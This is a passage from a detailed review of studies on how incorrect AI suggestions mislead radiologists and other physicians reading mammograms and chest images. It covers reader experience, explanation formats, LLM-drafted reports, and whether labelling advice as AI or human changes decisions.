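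Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should set their systems to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, since cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, against 25 seconds for cases with none. Meeting both conditions would probably take a more accurate system, because lowering the threshold of an existing one adds marks. A cancer that then gets a mark with a score of 8 no longer counts as missed, but the score may still reassure the reader.

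### A study without beginners

The Nottingham study shows that many years of practice do not prevent serious harm from false-negative suggestions. It cannot show whether experience reduces, increases or has no effect on that harm, because none of its readers was inexperienced. The ten readers differed in experience, but a comparison among so few would be as unreliable as the one among six readers in Milan.

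Beginners' sensitivity could plausibly fall by fewer points than experienced readers' and still end up lower. The median figures suggest that the Nottingham readers missed about 45 per cent of the cancers they would have recalled alone. If a beginner recalls only 40 per cent of these cancers unaided and is misled just as often, the beginner's sensitivity would fall by 18 points, to 22 per cent, while the experienced reader's falls by 32 points, to 39 per cent. To show that experience protects readers from this error, a study would therefore have to report both the loss and the remaining sensitivity for each group.

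According to Hall's 2026 article, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, contrasted the experienced readers' good judgement about false alarms with their vulnerability to false-negative suggestions. The contrast is real, but it does not show that experience was responsible for the good judgement. Without a comparison group, we can't rule out that beginners who saw the same low scores would have cleared the same women.

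Individual differences may matter as much as seniority. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, included only three radiologists. On images where the software had missed something, one radiologist was right 16.7 per cent of the time with the software's boxes on the screen and 66.7 per cent without them. The other two did slightly better with the boxes.

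The Nottingham readers were experienced with mammograms but had little exposure to AI, which the researchers list as another limitation. This is probably typical of British screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 accredited NHS readers had an average of 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. Regular use might teach readers which cancers a system tends to miss, or it might make them trust it more when it marks nothing. Clauser worries about the second outcome, and warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes it less accurate. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients, so that detecting a decline does not depend on readers noticing it.

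## Wrong AI results on chest images: radiologists, residents and other physicians

Wrong AI results also mislead people who read chest X-rays and CT scans, including radiologists with many years of practice. It is harder to tell whether experience protects them than it is for mammograms, because most researchers who tested chest images recorded their readers' experience but published accuracy under wrong advice only for all readers together. Experience can also mean specialty in studies that compare radiologists with emergency and hospital physicians.

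### Radiologists and other physicians with the same wrong diagnosis

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues included wrong advice on chest X-rays in a 2022 experiment with 220 American physicians, published in *Radiology* in 2024. The group consisted of 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents and the median time in practice was three years, so "radiologist" in this study usually means a radiology resident.

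Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays online with a simulated AI, which the researchers described as comparable to experts. The physician read a short clinical history, opened the image and, when ready, saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence level between 65 and 94 per cent. The physician could accept, change or reject the diagnosis. The AI was wrong on two of the eight cases, which the researchers chose at random for each physician. Unusually hard images therefore can't explain the drop in accuracy, though they might in the mammogram experiment with 92 radiologists.

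The study also varied the type of explanation physicians saw. Some saw what the researchers call a local explanation, a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical example of the suggested disease from an earlier patient.

| Explanation | Accuracy under correct advice | Accuracy under wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 45 of 191 (23.6%) |
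| Similar earlier case | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

Across both kinds of explanation, accuracy was 89 per cent with correct advice and 25 per cent with wrong advice, a slightly larger drop than among the Cologne beginners. Unaided accuracy is unknown because the physicians looked at each image before the advice appeared but did not record a diagnosis. The simple model applied earlier to the Cologne results would put it at about 69 per cent, in which case wrong advice lowered accuracy by 44 points and correct advice raised it by 20.

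The main results do not give accuracy under wrong advice separately for radiologists and other physicians, so the study can't show which group the errors harmed more. Usefulness ratings provide some indirect evidence that radiologists were better at noticing the errors. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher. But a reader can doubt a suggestion and still follow it, as the early-stage residents in Ankara did.

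When the AI's advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists more than similar cases did only if the AI expressed high confidence, and helped radiologists more only if it expressed low confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a confident AI with a box particularly swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were sceptical of an unsure AI that offered only a similar case. Physicians swayed by a confident box would presumably be at risk when the box is wrong, but the experiment had too few wrong suggestions to test this well.

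RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), which quotes Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, reports that both groups trusted the boxes too readily. The evidence is that boxes raised "simple trust", a measure of how quickly physicians side with the AI, for both correct and wrong advice. But physicians may decide faster with a box simply because it shows them where to look. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was only 2.5 points lower with boxes, a difference that could easily be chance, so it is uncertain whether boxes made them accept wrong advice more often.

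Research on other medical AI is similarly divided. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Only one of the eight wrong suggestions was a false negative. The AI called an X-ray normal when it showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and 10 of 48 physicians gave the correct diagnosis. When the AI reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 17 of 56 physicians correctly called it normal. The other six errors replaced one disease with another, so this study provides little evidence about the false-negative suggestions that did the most harm in Nottingham.

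### Cancers that radiologists could see for themselves

In a much smaller experiment, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) directly measured the effect of false reassurance (*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*). Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

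The first session had no AI. In the other three, a simulated AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal". It was wrong on 12 images, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. In one session the researchers said the AI's answer would be deleted, and in another that it would stay in the patient's record. In the last session it would again stay in the record, and a box marked the suspicious region on every image the AI labelled abnormal. The researchers dropped one radiologist who had suspected the deception, which left five.

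| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI answer deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI answer kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI answer kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. With five readers, each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 decisions and each figure for healthy patients on 40.

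The radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers when they read alone, so the AI led them to miss cancers they could see. This agrees with the Nottingham result. Bernstein and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates the effect, because radiologists should be harder to mislead on cases they find easy. But the experiment could also overstate it, because a wrong "normal" can't cause a miss when the reader would have missed the cancer anyway, and a real AI may often fail on those cancers.

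Keeping the AI's answer in the record seemed to make radiologists less willing to disagree with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told a student newspaper that a radiologist may be right to overrule the AI a hundred times, but the one mistake "is now in the patient's file" and could be used against the radiologist (The Brown Daily Herald, *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*, 2023). The evidence for this effect is weak. The difference between 86.0 and 80.5 per cent is about two decisions in 40 (P = 0.03), and the difference in missed cancers was not significant. However, nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect could be stronger in a hospital.

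The fall in missed cancers with boxes, from 33.0 to 20.7 per cent, is harder to explain, because the AI had called those images normal and put no boxes on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time. The Milan experiment with heatmaps had the same weakness.

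The researchers report no results by experience, and with five readers, each level of experience would have had only one or two people. All six participants are among the paper's authors, although they learned the study's true purpose only at the end.

### A more accurate AI and a less accurate one

In *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (2023), Lee, Hong and colleagues in Seoul compared thoracic radiologists and residents using real AI errors. The 20 radiologists had 5 to 18 years of experience, and the 10 residents had 2 or 3. All 30 read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, first without AI. The researchers then divided the readers into two equally skilled groups and gave one an accurate AI and the other a weaker version trained on a tenth of the data. The readers did not know that there were two systems.

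The accurate AI improved the readers' ability to tell cancers from normal X-rays from 0.77 to 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weaker AI left it at 0.75, but some individual decisions went wrong. In one example from RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), a radiologist with 17 years of experience correctly marked a three-centimetre lung cancer when reading alone, then withdrew the finding when the weaker AI classified the X-ray as normal.

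Readers followed the weaker AI almost as often as the accurate one. They changed their reading to match the AI in 229 of 386 cases (59 per cent) with the weaker system and in 224 of 334 (67 per cent) with the accurate one. These totals presumably include only cases in which the AI had disagreed with them. The difference in accuracy was much larger on X-rays of intermediate difficulty, where the accurate AI was right 85 per cent of the time and the weaker one 45 per cent. On easy X-rays, the accurate AI was right 100 per cent of the time and the weaker one 95 per cent.

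The weaker AI made few mistakes on easy X-rays, so readers had few chances to catch it in an obvious error. Its mistakes were concentrated on the images where readers most want a second opinion and find it hardest to check. In studies that simulate AI, researchers can plant errors on easy or hard images, which is one reason the results may not carry over to a real product.

The Seoul researchers found no association between readers' characteristics and their accuracy with AI, and AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* lists expertise among those characteristics. The published summaries don't report accuracy separately for the 10 residents and the 20 thoracic radiologists. As in the study of 140 radiologists, averaging correct and wrong suggestions together could also hide larger gains and larger losses among residents.

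### Larger gains for junior readers

Chest imaging studies offer some support for larger gains among more junior readers. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a 2021 review, describes lung nodule studies in which only these readers improved significantly with AI. In one, residents improved from 0.768 to 0.901 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, while qualified radiologists did not improve significantly.

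Some researchers infer from mammography that junior physicians lose more accuracy when AI is wrong on chest images. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) combines a Taiwanese study, in which the most junior readers gained most from AI, with the Cologne mammography experiment, and concludes that both the gain and the risk are concentrated among junior physicians. The inference is reasonable, but it joins results from different tasks. The paper also says experience is not a "sufficient safeguard", because emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points with AI on subtle cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung). That result shows that specialists can miss subtle signs without AI, but not how they respond when the AI is wrong.

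AI does not always make junior readers more accurate. In a 2026 study of four commercial chest X-ray systems, AI saved some readers 6 to 17 seconds per case but did not improve diagnostic accuracy, and false positives increased (EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*). Omnicuris' *AI in chest radiography* describes what appears to be the same study. Five residents with one to six years of experience read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once unaided and once with each system. The comparison with unaided reading makes it easier to attribute the rise in false positives to the AI, but five residents are too few to show whether experience reduced it.

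### Persuasive explanations from language models

The clearest sign that expertise protects readers of chest images comes from a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital gave ten readers 100 chest cases (X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans) with diagnoses suggested by large language models. The wrong suggestions were the models' actual mistakes. GPT-5, working from descriptions that radiologists had written, was right in 76 per cent of cases. GPT-4o, an older model that looked at the images themselves, was right in 27 per cent.

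AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that expertise reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half (odds ratio 0.54). At that ratio, if less expert readers accepted 50 per cent of wrong suggestions, more expert readers would accept about 35 per cent. Readers' confidence in their own answers also reduced the odds, but by less (odds ratio 0.80).

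The researchers scored the quality of each model's reasoning. Higher-scoring reasoning made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but it also raised their odds of accepting a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed a synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, in a woman with a lump on her chest wall. It described the scan convincingly, and four of the five readers who saw the suggestion accepted it.

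Readers apparently chose a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so the study could record when a suggestion changed a right answer into a wrong one. But the study had only ten readers, however many readings each contributed, and there can't have been more than a few in the more expert group. Song and colleagues also warn that expertise may lead a reader to hold on to a wrong first impression when the model is right.

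The format of the advice may matter as much as its quality. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 radiologists on CT and MRI scans from all parts of the body. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 25 to 31 per cent of the time when the language model gave one answer, and 63 to 80 per cent of the time when the wrong answer came first in a list of five.

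### Errors in reports that AI drafts

AI systems can also write a first draft of the whole report, which the radiologist then corrects. According to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers of one large set of chest X-rays found false-positive findings in 11.3 per cent of AI reports and 9.7 per cent of radiologists' reports. Findings were missed in 18.5 per cent of AI reports and 17.8 per cent of radiologists' reports. A speaker quoted in RSNA's *AI and chest X-rays debate* put the rate of invented findings at 5 to 55 per cent, depending on the model.

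In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one radiologist and two residents report 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template that described a normal chest or from a draft written by GPT-4. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports. Those that began as AI drafts had 0.27 clinically significant errors on average, compared with 0.38 for those that began from the template, a difference that could be due to chance. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with the AI drafts and 573 seconds with the template.

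The readers must have corrected many of the planted errors. The 15 faulty drafts contained at least 15 errors in total, and only about eight clinically significant errors remained in all 30 AI-assisted reports, though some of the planted errors may have been too minor to count as clinically significant. This is more encouraging than the results with single diagnoses, perhaps because a reader who edits a report line by line has to consider each statement separately.

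The study is too small to show that drafts are safe, and four of the researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI. They compared the drafts with the normal template, which can also mislead readers because an abnormality stays out of the report unless the reader adds it. The screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI draft, whether or not it was correct. This draws attention to invented findings but doesn't help readers notice missing ones, as with unmarked cancers on mammograms. Acosta and colleagues do not report separate results for the radiologist and the two residents, and comparing one person with two would mean little.

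Senior radiologists may be more critical of AI-written reports than residents are. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), both groups rated the original reports above the AI-generated ones, and the difference was larger among the senior radiologists. The researchers suggest that experienced radiologists may be better at identifying errors. The larger difference could also reflect stronger preferences about how a report should read. A low rating does not show that the reader found a particular mistake, or would have corrected it in a draft before signing.

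## Whether advice labelled as AI weighs differently from advice labelled as human

In every experiment described so far, the readers believed that the wrong advice came from a computer, so the results can't show whether a colleague's wrong advice would have misled them as much. The most direct test gave physicians the same advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly change their accuracy. In breast screening, panels recall few of the women whom only the AI has flagged, but the label may not be the reason.

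### Three expectations

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) review experiments with conflicting results on whether people favour advice from humans or algorithms. In some, people preferred a human adviser or avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake (algorithm aversion). In others, they followed an algorithm more readily than a person (algorithm appreciation), although this preference was weaker among people who knew the subject well. Another possibility is that people rely on advice regardless of its source.

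If radiologists are averse to algorithms, labelling advice as AI should make them less likely to follow it, which would partly protect them from wrong suggestions but reduce the benefit of correct ones. If they favour algorithmic advice, the label should make them more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. If they follow advice regardless of its source, the label should make no difference.

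In the economics experiment on chest X-rays, radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading. People often discount a colleague's opinion in the same way, so this result alone doesn't show that the AI label made a difference.

### CHEST-AI and Dr. S. Johnson

Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each physician read eight chest X-rays online. Every X-ray came with a short clinical history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis.

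Human experts had prepared all of this advice, but one group of participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the other that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions claimed a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Each participant saw only one label, because the researchers feared that people who saw both would adjust their ratings to fit their general attitude to AI.

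For each participant, the researchers chose two of the eight cases at random and gave wrong diagnoses for them, supported by plausible findings. On each case, physicians rated four things from 1 to 7: whether they agreed with the findings, found them useful, trusted the source, and would consult it again. They also accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and named another.

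| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under correct advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Accuracy under wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Fall | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |
| Effect of the label on accuracy | not significant (P = 0.183) | not significant (P = 0.081) |
| How much lower they rated AI-labelled advice | 0.53 points (P = 0.001) | 0.22 points (P = 0.165) |
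| How much lower they rated wrong advice | 1.00 point | 0.40 points |

The falls, ratings and P values are published results. The accuracy figures in the first two rows are calculated from the falls and from the shares of physicians who accepted both, one or neither of their two wrong suggestions.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about as much among radiologists as among the other physicians, although the radiologists were more accurate. As in the Cologne study, the drop is measured against correct advice, because nobody read the X-rays unaided. Gaube and colleagues left out unaided reading on purpose. They argue that checking a proposed diagnosis is a different task from making one from scratch, so a fair test of the label should give everyone advice.

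They also conclude that physicians tended to agree with the advice, particularly those with less expertise. The figures support the claim about expertise only for wrong advice. Over all eight cases, radiologists accepted the proposed diagnosis about 80 per cent of the time and the other physicians about 72 per cent. The less expert group accepted more of the wrong diagnoses and rejected more of the correct ones, which suggests that they were worse at telling the two apart rather than more inclined to follow advice.

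### How firm the null result is

The label did not significantly change accuracy in either group, and the researchers found no sign that wrong advice did more harm under one label than the other. This is the best evidence that readers follow a wrong suggestion from an AI about as readily as one from a human expert. It is evidence against both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, at least as explanations of what physicians do.

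A modest effect of the label remains possible. If the two labels divided the radiologists about equally, each label covers about 138 readings with wrong advice. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the labels would then extend about 12 percentage points either way, and the interval for the other physicians would be about as wide. An eight-point difference in accuracy under wrong advice could easily have gone undetected.

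It is also uncertain whether only radiologists are averse to AI advice. The researchers analysed radiologists and other physicians separately, as planned, and the drop in ratings under the AI label was statistically significant only for radiologists. But the difference between the two drops, 0.53 points for radiologists and 0.22 for other physicians, is small enough to be due to chance.

### Lower ratings, same decisions

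The radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower than advice labelled as human, but they still followed it. Gaube and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The difference in ratings, about half a point on a seven-point scale, may have been too small to affect their decisions. The ratings may not have reflected what the physicians really thought. Or the physicians may have given answers they considered socially acceptable.

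Another possible reason is that two of the four questions were about the source in general, such as whether the physician would consult CHEST-AI again. A radiologist can be reluctant to rely on software in future and still think its diagnosis of a particular X-ray looks right. The decision to accept or reject the advice depends on the image and the proposed findings, which were the same under both labels.

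A proposed diagnosis may also influence a reader before they consider whether to trust its source. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored physicians to one diagnosis and led them to look for features that fitted it. If so, a wrong suggestion of pneumonia would lead a reader to look for signs of pneumonia, largely regardless of what they thought of its source. The experiment did not test this explanation.

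Radiologists rated wrong advice a full point lower than correct advice, so on average they noticed a problem, yet they accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. Physicians in general felt less confident when they relied on wrong advice. A survey of radiologists' trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to how often a wrong suggestion will mislead them.

### What counted as a correct answer

The accuracy scores measure whether physicians were right to accept or reject the advice more than whether they made the right diagnosis. Accepting correct advice counted as a correct answer, and so did rejecting wrong advice, whatever diagnosis the physician gave instead. If the X-ray showed a broken rib, the advice was pneumonia, and the physician answered "tumour", that answer would have scored as correct.

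The scores under wrong advice therefore probably overstate how often the physicians reached the right diagnosis. A smaller error in the other direction comes from scoring physicians as wrong when they accepted a wrong diagnosis but added a useful correction. The comparison between labels is not affected, because the same rule applied to both, and the researchers wanted to know whether people take the advice. But the 50 per cent is not the share of radiologists who would have given the patient the right diagnosis.

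### Physicians who were always or never misled

Gaube and colleagues also classified individual physicians as "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong suggestions they received, and "critical" if they rejected both. Many physicians with fairly high overall accuracy were susceptible. The table compares the observed numbers with those expected by chance if everyone in a group had the same probability of rejecting a wrong suggestion.

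| Wrong suggestions accepted | Radiologists, observed | Radiologists, by chance | Other physicians, observed | Other physicians, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 38 (27.5%) | 24.6% | 53 (41.7%) | 38.7% |
| One | 61 (44.2%) | 50.0% | 52 (40.9%) | 47.0% |
| Neither | 39 (28.3%) | 25.4% | 22 (17.3%) | 14.3% |

Each physician received only two wrong suggestions, so accepting both or rejecting both would often happen by chance. A radiologist who rejects wrong advice at random half of the time has a 25 per cent chance of accepting both suggestions and a 25 per cent chance of rejecting both. The observed shares are only slightly larger. In each group, about four more physicians than expected accepted both and about four more rejected both, a difference that could be due to chance.

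Physicians probably differ in how easily they are misled, but this experiment can't show which ones are more susceptible. That would take perhaps ten or twenty wrong suggestions per person, and participants would probably notice so many errors and stop trusting the advice.

The effect of incorrect advice also varied by X-ray. On two of the eight, the disease was in a place where readers often overlook it, behind the heart or at the top of a lung, and accuracy depended heavily on whether the advice was correct. On another, physicians were fairly accurate whether the advice was right or wrong. A physician who happened to get wrong advice on the first two had a much harder test than one who got it on easy cases.

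### Experience in the labelling experiment

Radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate (P = 0.003), as were those who identified more strongly with the profession (P = 0.042). Neither characteristic was associated with accuracy among the other physicians. But none of the characteristics measured, which also included knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, significantly predicted who was susceptible to incorrect advice.

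These two findings are compatible. Six of the eight answers in each radiologist's accuracy score were on cases with correct advice, so senior radiologists could have scored higher just by recognising correct diagnoses more reliably. The analysis didn't test whether the effect of years of practice was different when the advice was wrong. Susceptibility was based on only two answers per radiologist, which makes it too noisy to reveal anything but strong associations.

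The sample was also young, with more than two thirds of the radiologists under 35 and an average of about seven years of experience. The result somewhat supports the view that experience does not predict who is misled, but it provides little evidence about radiologists with twenty years of experience.

### Arrows and labels with correct advice only

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment by the same group, using the same X-rays. This time, 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians received only correct advice, again credited to either CHEST-AI or Dr. S. Johnson. On half of the cases, arrows on the image pointed to the area that had supposedly determined the diagnosis. The analysis excluded two cases, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to point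 to, and the other because of a technical fault.

This time, physicians in the two groups combined were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI (odds ratio 2.10, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59). Within each group the difference was smaller and not significant, at 3.2 points among radiologists and 4.2 among the other physicians.

The odds ratio of 2.10 applies only to advice without arrows. For a typical case and a physician outside radiology, the published model implies these chances of a correct answer:

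| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without arrows | about 85% | about 92% |
| With arrows | about 93% | about 94% |

The label made almost no difference when the image had arrows on it. This may be because physicians who can see where the disease is supposed to be don't need to consider whether the advice came from AI or a human. However, the evidence that arrows reduced the label's effect is weak (P = 0.139).

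Because the advice was always correct, "more accurate" can only mean that physicians agreed with it more often. The result suggests mild deference to the AI, which would help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, but the experiment included no wrong advice and so couldn't measure the harm. Gaube and colleagues left out errors because they wanted to test an ideal system and because, with only eight cases, a few mistakes might have made the adviser look incompetent. They found similar accuracy in both experiments on the comparable cases, those with correct advice and no arrows, and infer that these participants would have followed wrong advice too, which is plausible but untested.

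Ratings of the advice hardly differed by label. Radiologists rated advice 0.02 points higher when it was labelled as AI, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. The paper's abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but its results do not support this. Radiologists did report more confidence in their diagnosis under the AI label, by 0.32 points on the seven-point scale, while the other physicians' confidence barely changed. The researchers suggest that radiologists may think an AI looks at an image differently from a person, and so treat its agreement as stronger support than a colleague's. That would fit the finding in the economics experiment that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

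The aversion to AI advice that radiologists showed in 2021 had disappeared by 2023. The researchers traced the change to higher ratings of the AI. For correct advice without arrows, the AI's average rating was 4.96 in the first experiment and 5.28 in the second, while the human adviser's hardly changed (5.28 and 5.26). Only the first group had seen their adviser make mistakes, so the difference fits earlier findings that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's.

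The two samples being compared were recruited two years apart, and opinions of AI may have changed in between, although the researchers found no differences in attitudes to AI or knowledge of it that would account for the result. The public data from the first experiment allow a better test. Because the cases came in random order, one could check whether participants rated CHEST-AI lower after seeing their first wrong suggestion, and whether ratings of Dr. Johnson dropped less.

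### Women flagged only by the AI

If an AI replaces or joins the readers in breast screening, the panel that settles disagreements has to weigh the AI's flags against colleagues' opinions. Unlike in the labelling experiments, the AI and the human readers flag different women.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial provides the largest comparison. Two radiologists and a commercial AI each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women without knowing the others' opinions, and any woman flagged by at least one of the three went to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the panel's decisions on the 5,480 women it discussed, as a team led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute described them in 2025. The last column is calculated from the reported figures.

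| Flagged by | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | about 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | about 14 |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | about 10 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | about 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | about 282 |

The panel recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI. But the few women it recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on one radiologist's flag. Dembrower's team interprets this as a sign that radiologists rely less on the AI than on each other, and warns that this may hide some of the benefit of AI in screening.

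The cancer rates suggest that the panel set a higher bar for the AI's flags. If it had applied the same standard to every flag, the cancer rates among the women it recalled would probably have been more similar. This evidence is not conclusive because the rates are averages. The AI's flags may have consisted of a few fairly clear cancers and many obvious false alarms, in which case even an unbiased panel would recall a small share of the women flagged and find cancer in many of the women it recalled.

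The researchers are also cautious because the AI may flag mammograms whose signs are less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that sees nothing suspicious has a reason not to recall the woman, whether the AI or a radiologist flagged her mammogram. Only cancers that appear later among the women it did not recall can show whether the panel was too sceptical, and the team planned that analysis for when the follow-up was complete.

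The published summaries don't state whether the panel could see who had flagged each mammogram. Dembrower's interpretation assumes that the panel knew. If it didn't, the pattern would have to come from the images alone.

The second row of the table covers women whom both radiologists flagged and the AI did not. The panel recalled more than half of them, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. The absence of an AI flag was strong evidence that a woman was healthy, but the panel gave it little weight. The Nottingham readers, who saw marks from the same manufacturer's AI while they were reading, made the opposite mistake. In the Swedish trial, the radiologists had recorded their opinions first, which may have made the absence of a flag easier to overrule.

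### Panels that knew the source

In the British study of arbitration, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the panels knew which opinions came from the AI. Panel members worked in pairs and saw the AI's findings as boxes on the images and the human readers' opinions on paper. The researchers could not hide this difference and note that it would also be visible in practice. The 93 cancers mentioned earlier, which doctors dismissed despite a correct AI warning, came from this study.

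The panels' decisions look more reasonable in detail. The original screening had detected only 13 of the 93 cancers. Another 28 came to light between screening rounds and 52 at the next round, so the human readers had not acted on those at first either. Experts had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases. The AI's boxes were in the wrong place in 36 of these. In 24 the AI had marked only the cancer, in 20 it had marked the cancer and other areas, and in four it had found one cancer and missed another in the same woman.

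The panels could also compare images with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. A shadow that has not changed in three years is usually harmless. Earlier mammograms were available for three quarters of the rejected cancers, compared with about half of all the cases that the panels considered in the AI arm.

The AI also flagged 3,124 women without cancer for recall, and the panels correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them, or 74 per cent. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for every cancer they dismissed.

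The study allows a rough comparison with flags from a human second reader. It followed the same women through two versions of screening, one with two human readers and one with the AI in place of the second. Of these women, 371 had a cancer that surfaced between rounds or at the next round. Before the panel met, at least one reader had flagged 124 of them in the AI version and 51 in the human version. The panels kept the flags for 31 of the 124 women (25%) in the AI version and 21 of the 51 (41%) in the human version.

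The two sets of warnings differ in more than their source, so what looks like discounting may have other causes. The extra cancers in the AI version were ones that human readers had not seen, and some of the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. Still, readers were lukewarm about the AI. After the study, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports almost the same numbers from a live screening programme as the Swedish trial. The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional review by senior readers, who recalled 55 women (4.1 per cent) and found 11 cancers. One in five of the recalled women had cancer, close to the 21.9 per cent in the centre's routine screening. By that measure, the senior readers applied their usual standard to the AI's flags, and the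 low recall rate reflects the number of false alarms. They dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at earlier mammograms.

### Telling the second reader who read first

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in and around Strasbourg acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was a commercial AI for half of the cases and one of five radiologists for the other half. The second reader saw the first reader's marks as identical boxes and could confirm, dismiss or add to them. For a random half of the cases, the screen also showed whether the first reader was an AI or a person. The AI's manufacturer is among the paper's listed affiliations.

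Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1 per cent of cases when they knew the first reader's identity and in 13.6 per cent when they didn't (P = 0.029). In the abstract, the increase is attributed to learning that the first reader was an AI, but in the results section it is attributed to learning whether the first reader was an AI or a human. The percentages match 84 and 60 corrections out of 440, which would fit either description. If the results section is right, the increase could have come partly from knowing that the first reader was human, and the study would not show that an AI label makes readers more critical.

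The researchers also report that, after adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, second readers were about twice as likely to reach a correct decision after an AI's reading as after a human's. They attribute this mainly to readers overturning the AI's false alarms. But this analysis includes the cases in which the second reader did not know the source, and the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Readers dismissed 63 per cent of its false alarms about macrocalcifications, coarse calcium deposits that are usually harmless, but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses.

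Even a clear effect of disclosure in Strasbourg would mean something different from an effect of the label in the chest X-ray experiments, where CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson came with the same claimed reliability. The second readers in Strasbourg had received a summary of the AI's performance and typical mistakes, and the AI did raise more false alarms than the radiologists. Knowing that a box came from the AI therefore gave them accurate information about how likely it was to be wrong, and it was reasonable for a reader to become more sceptical because of it.

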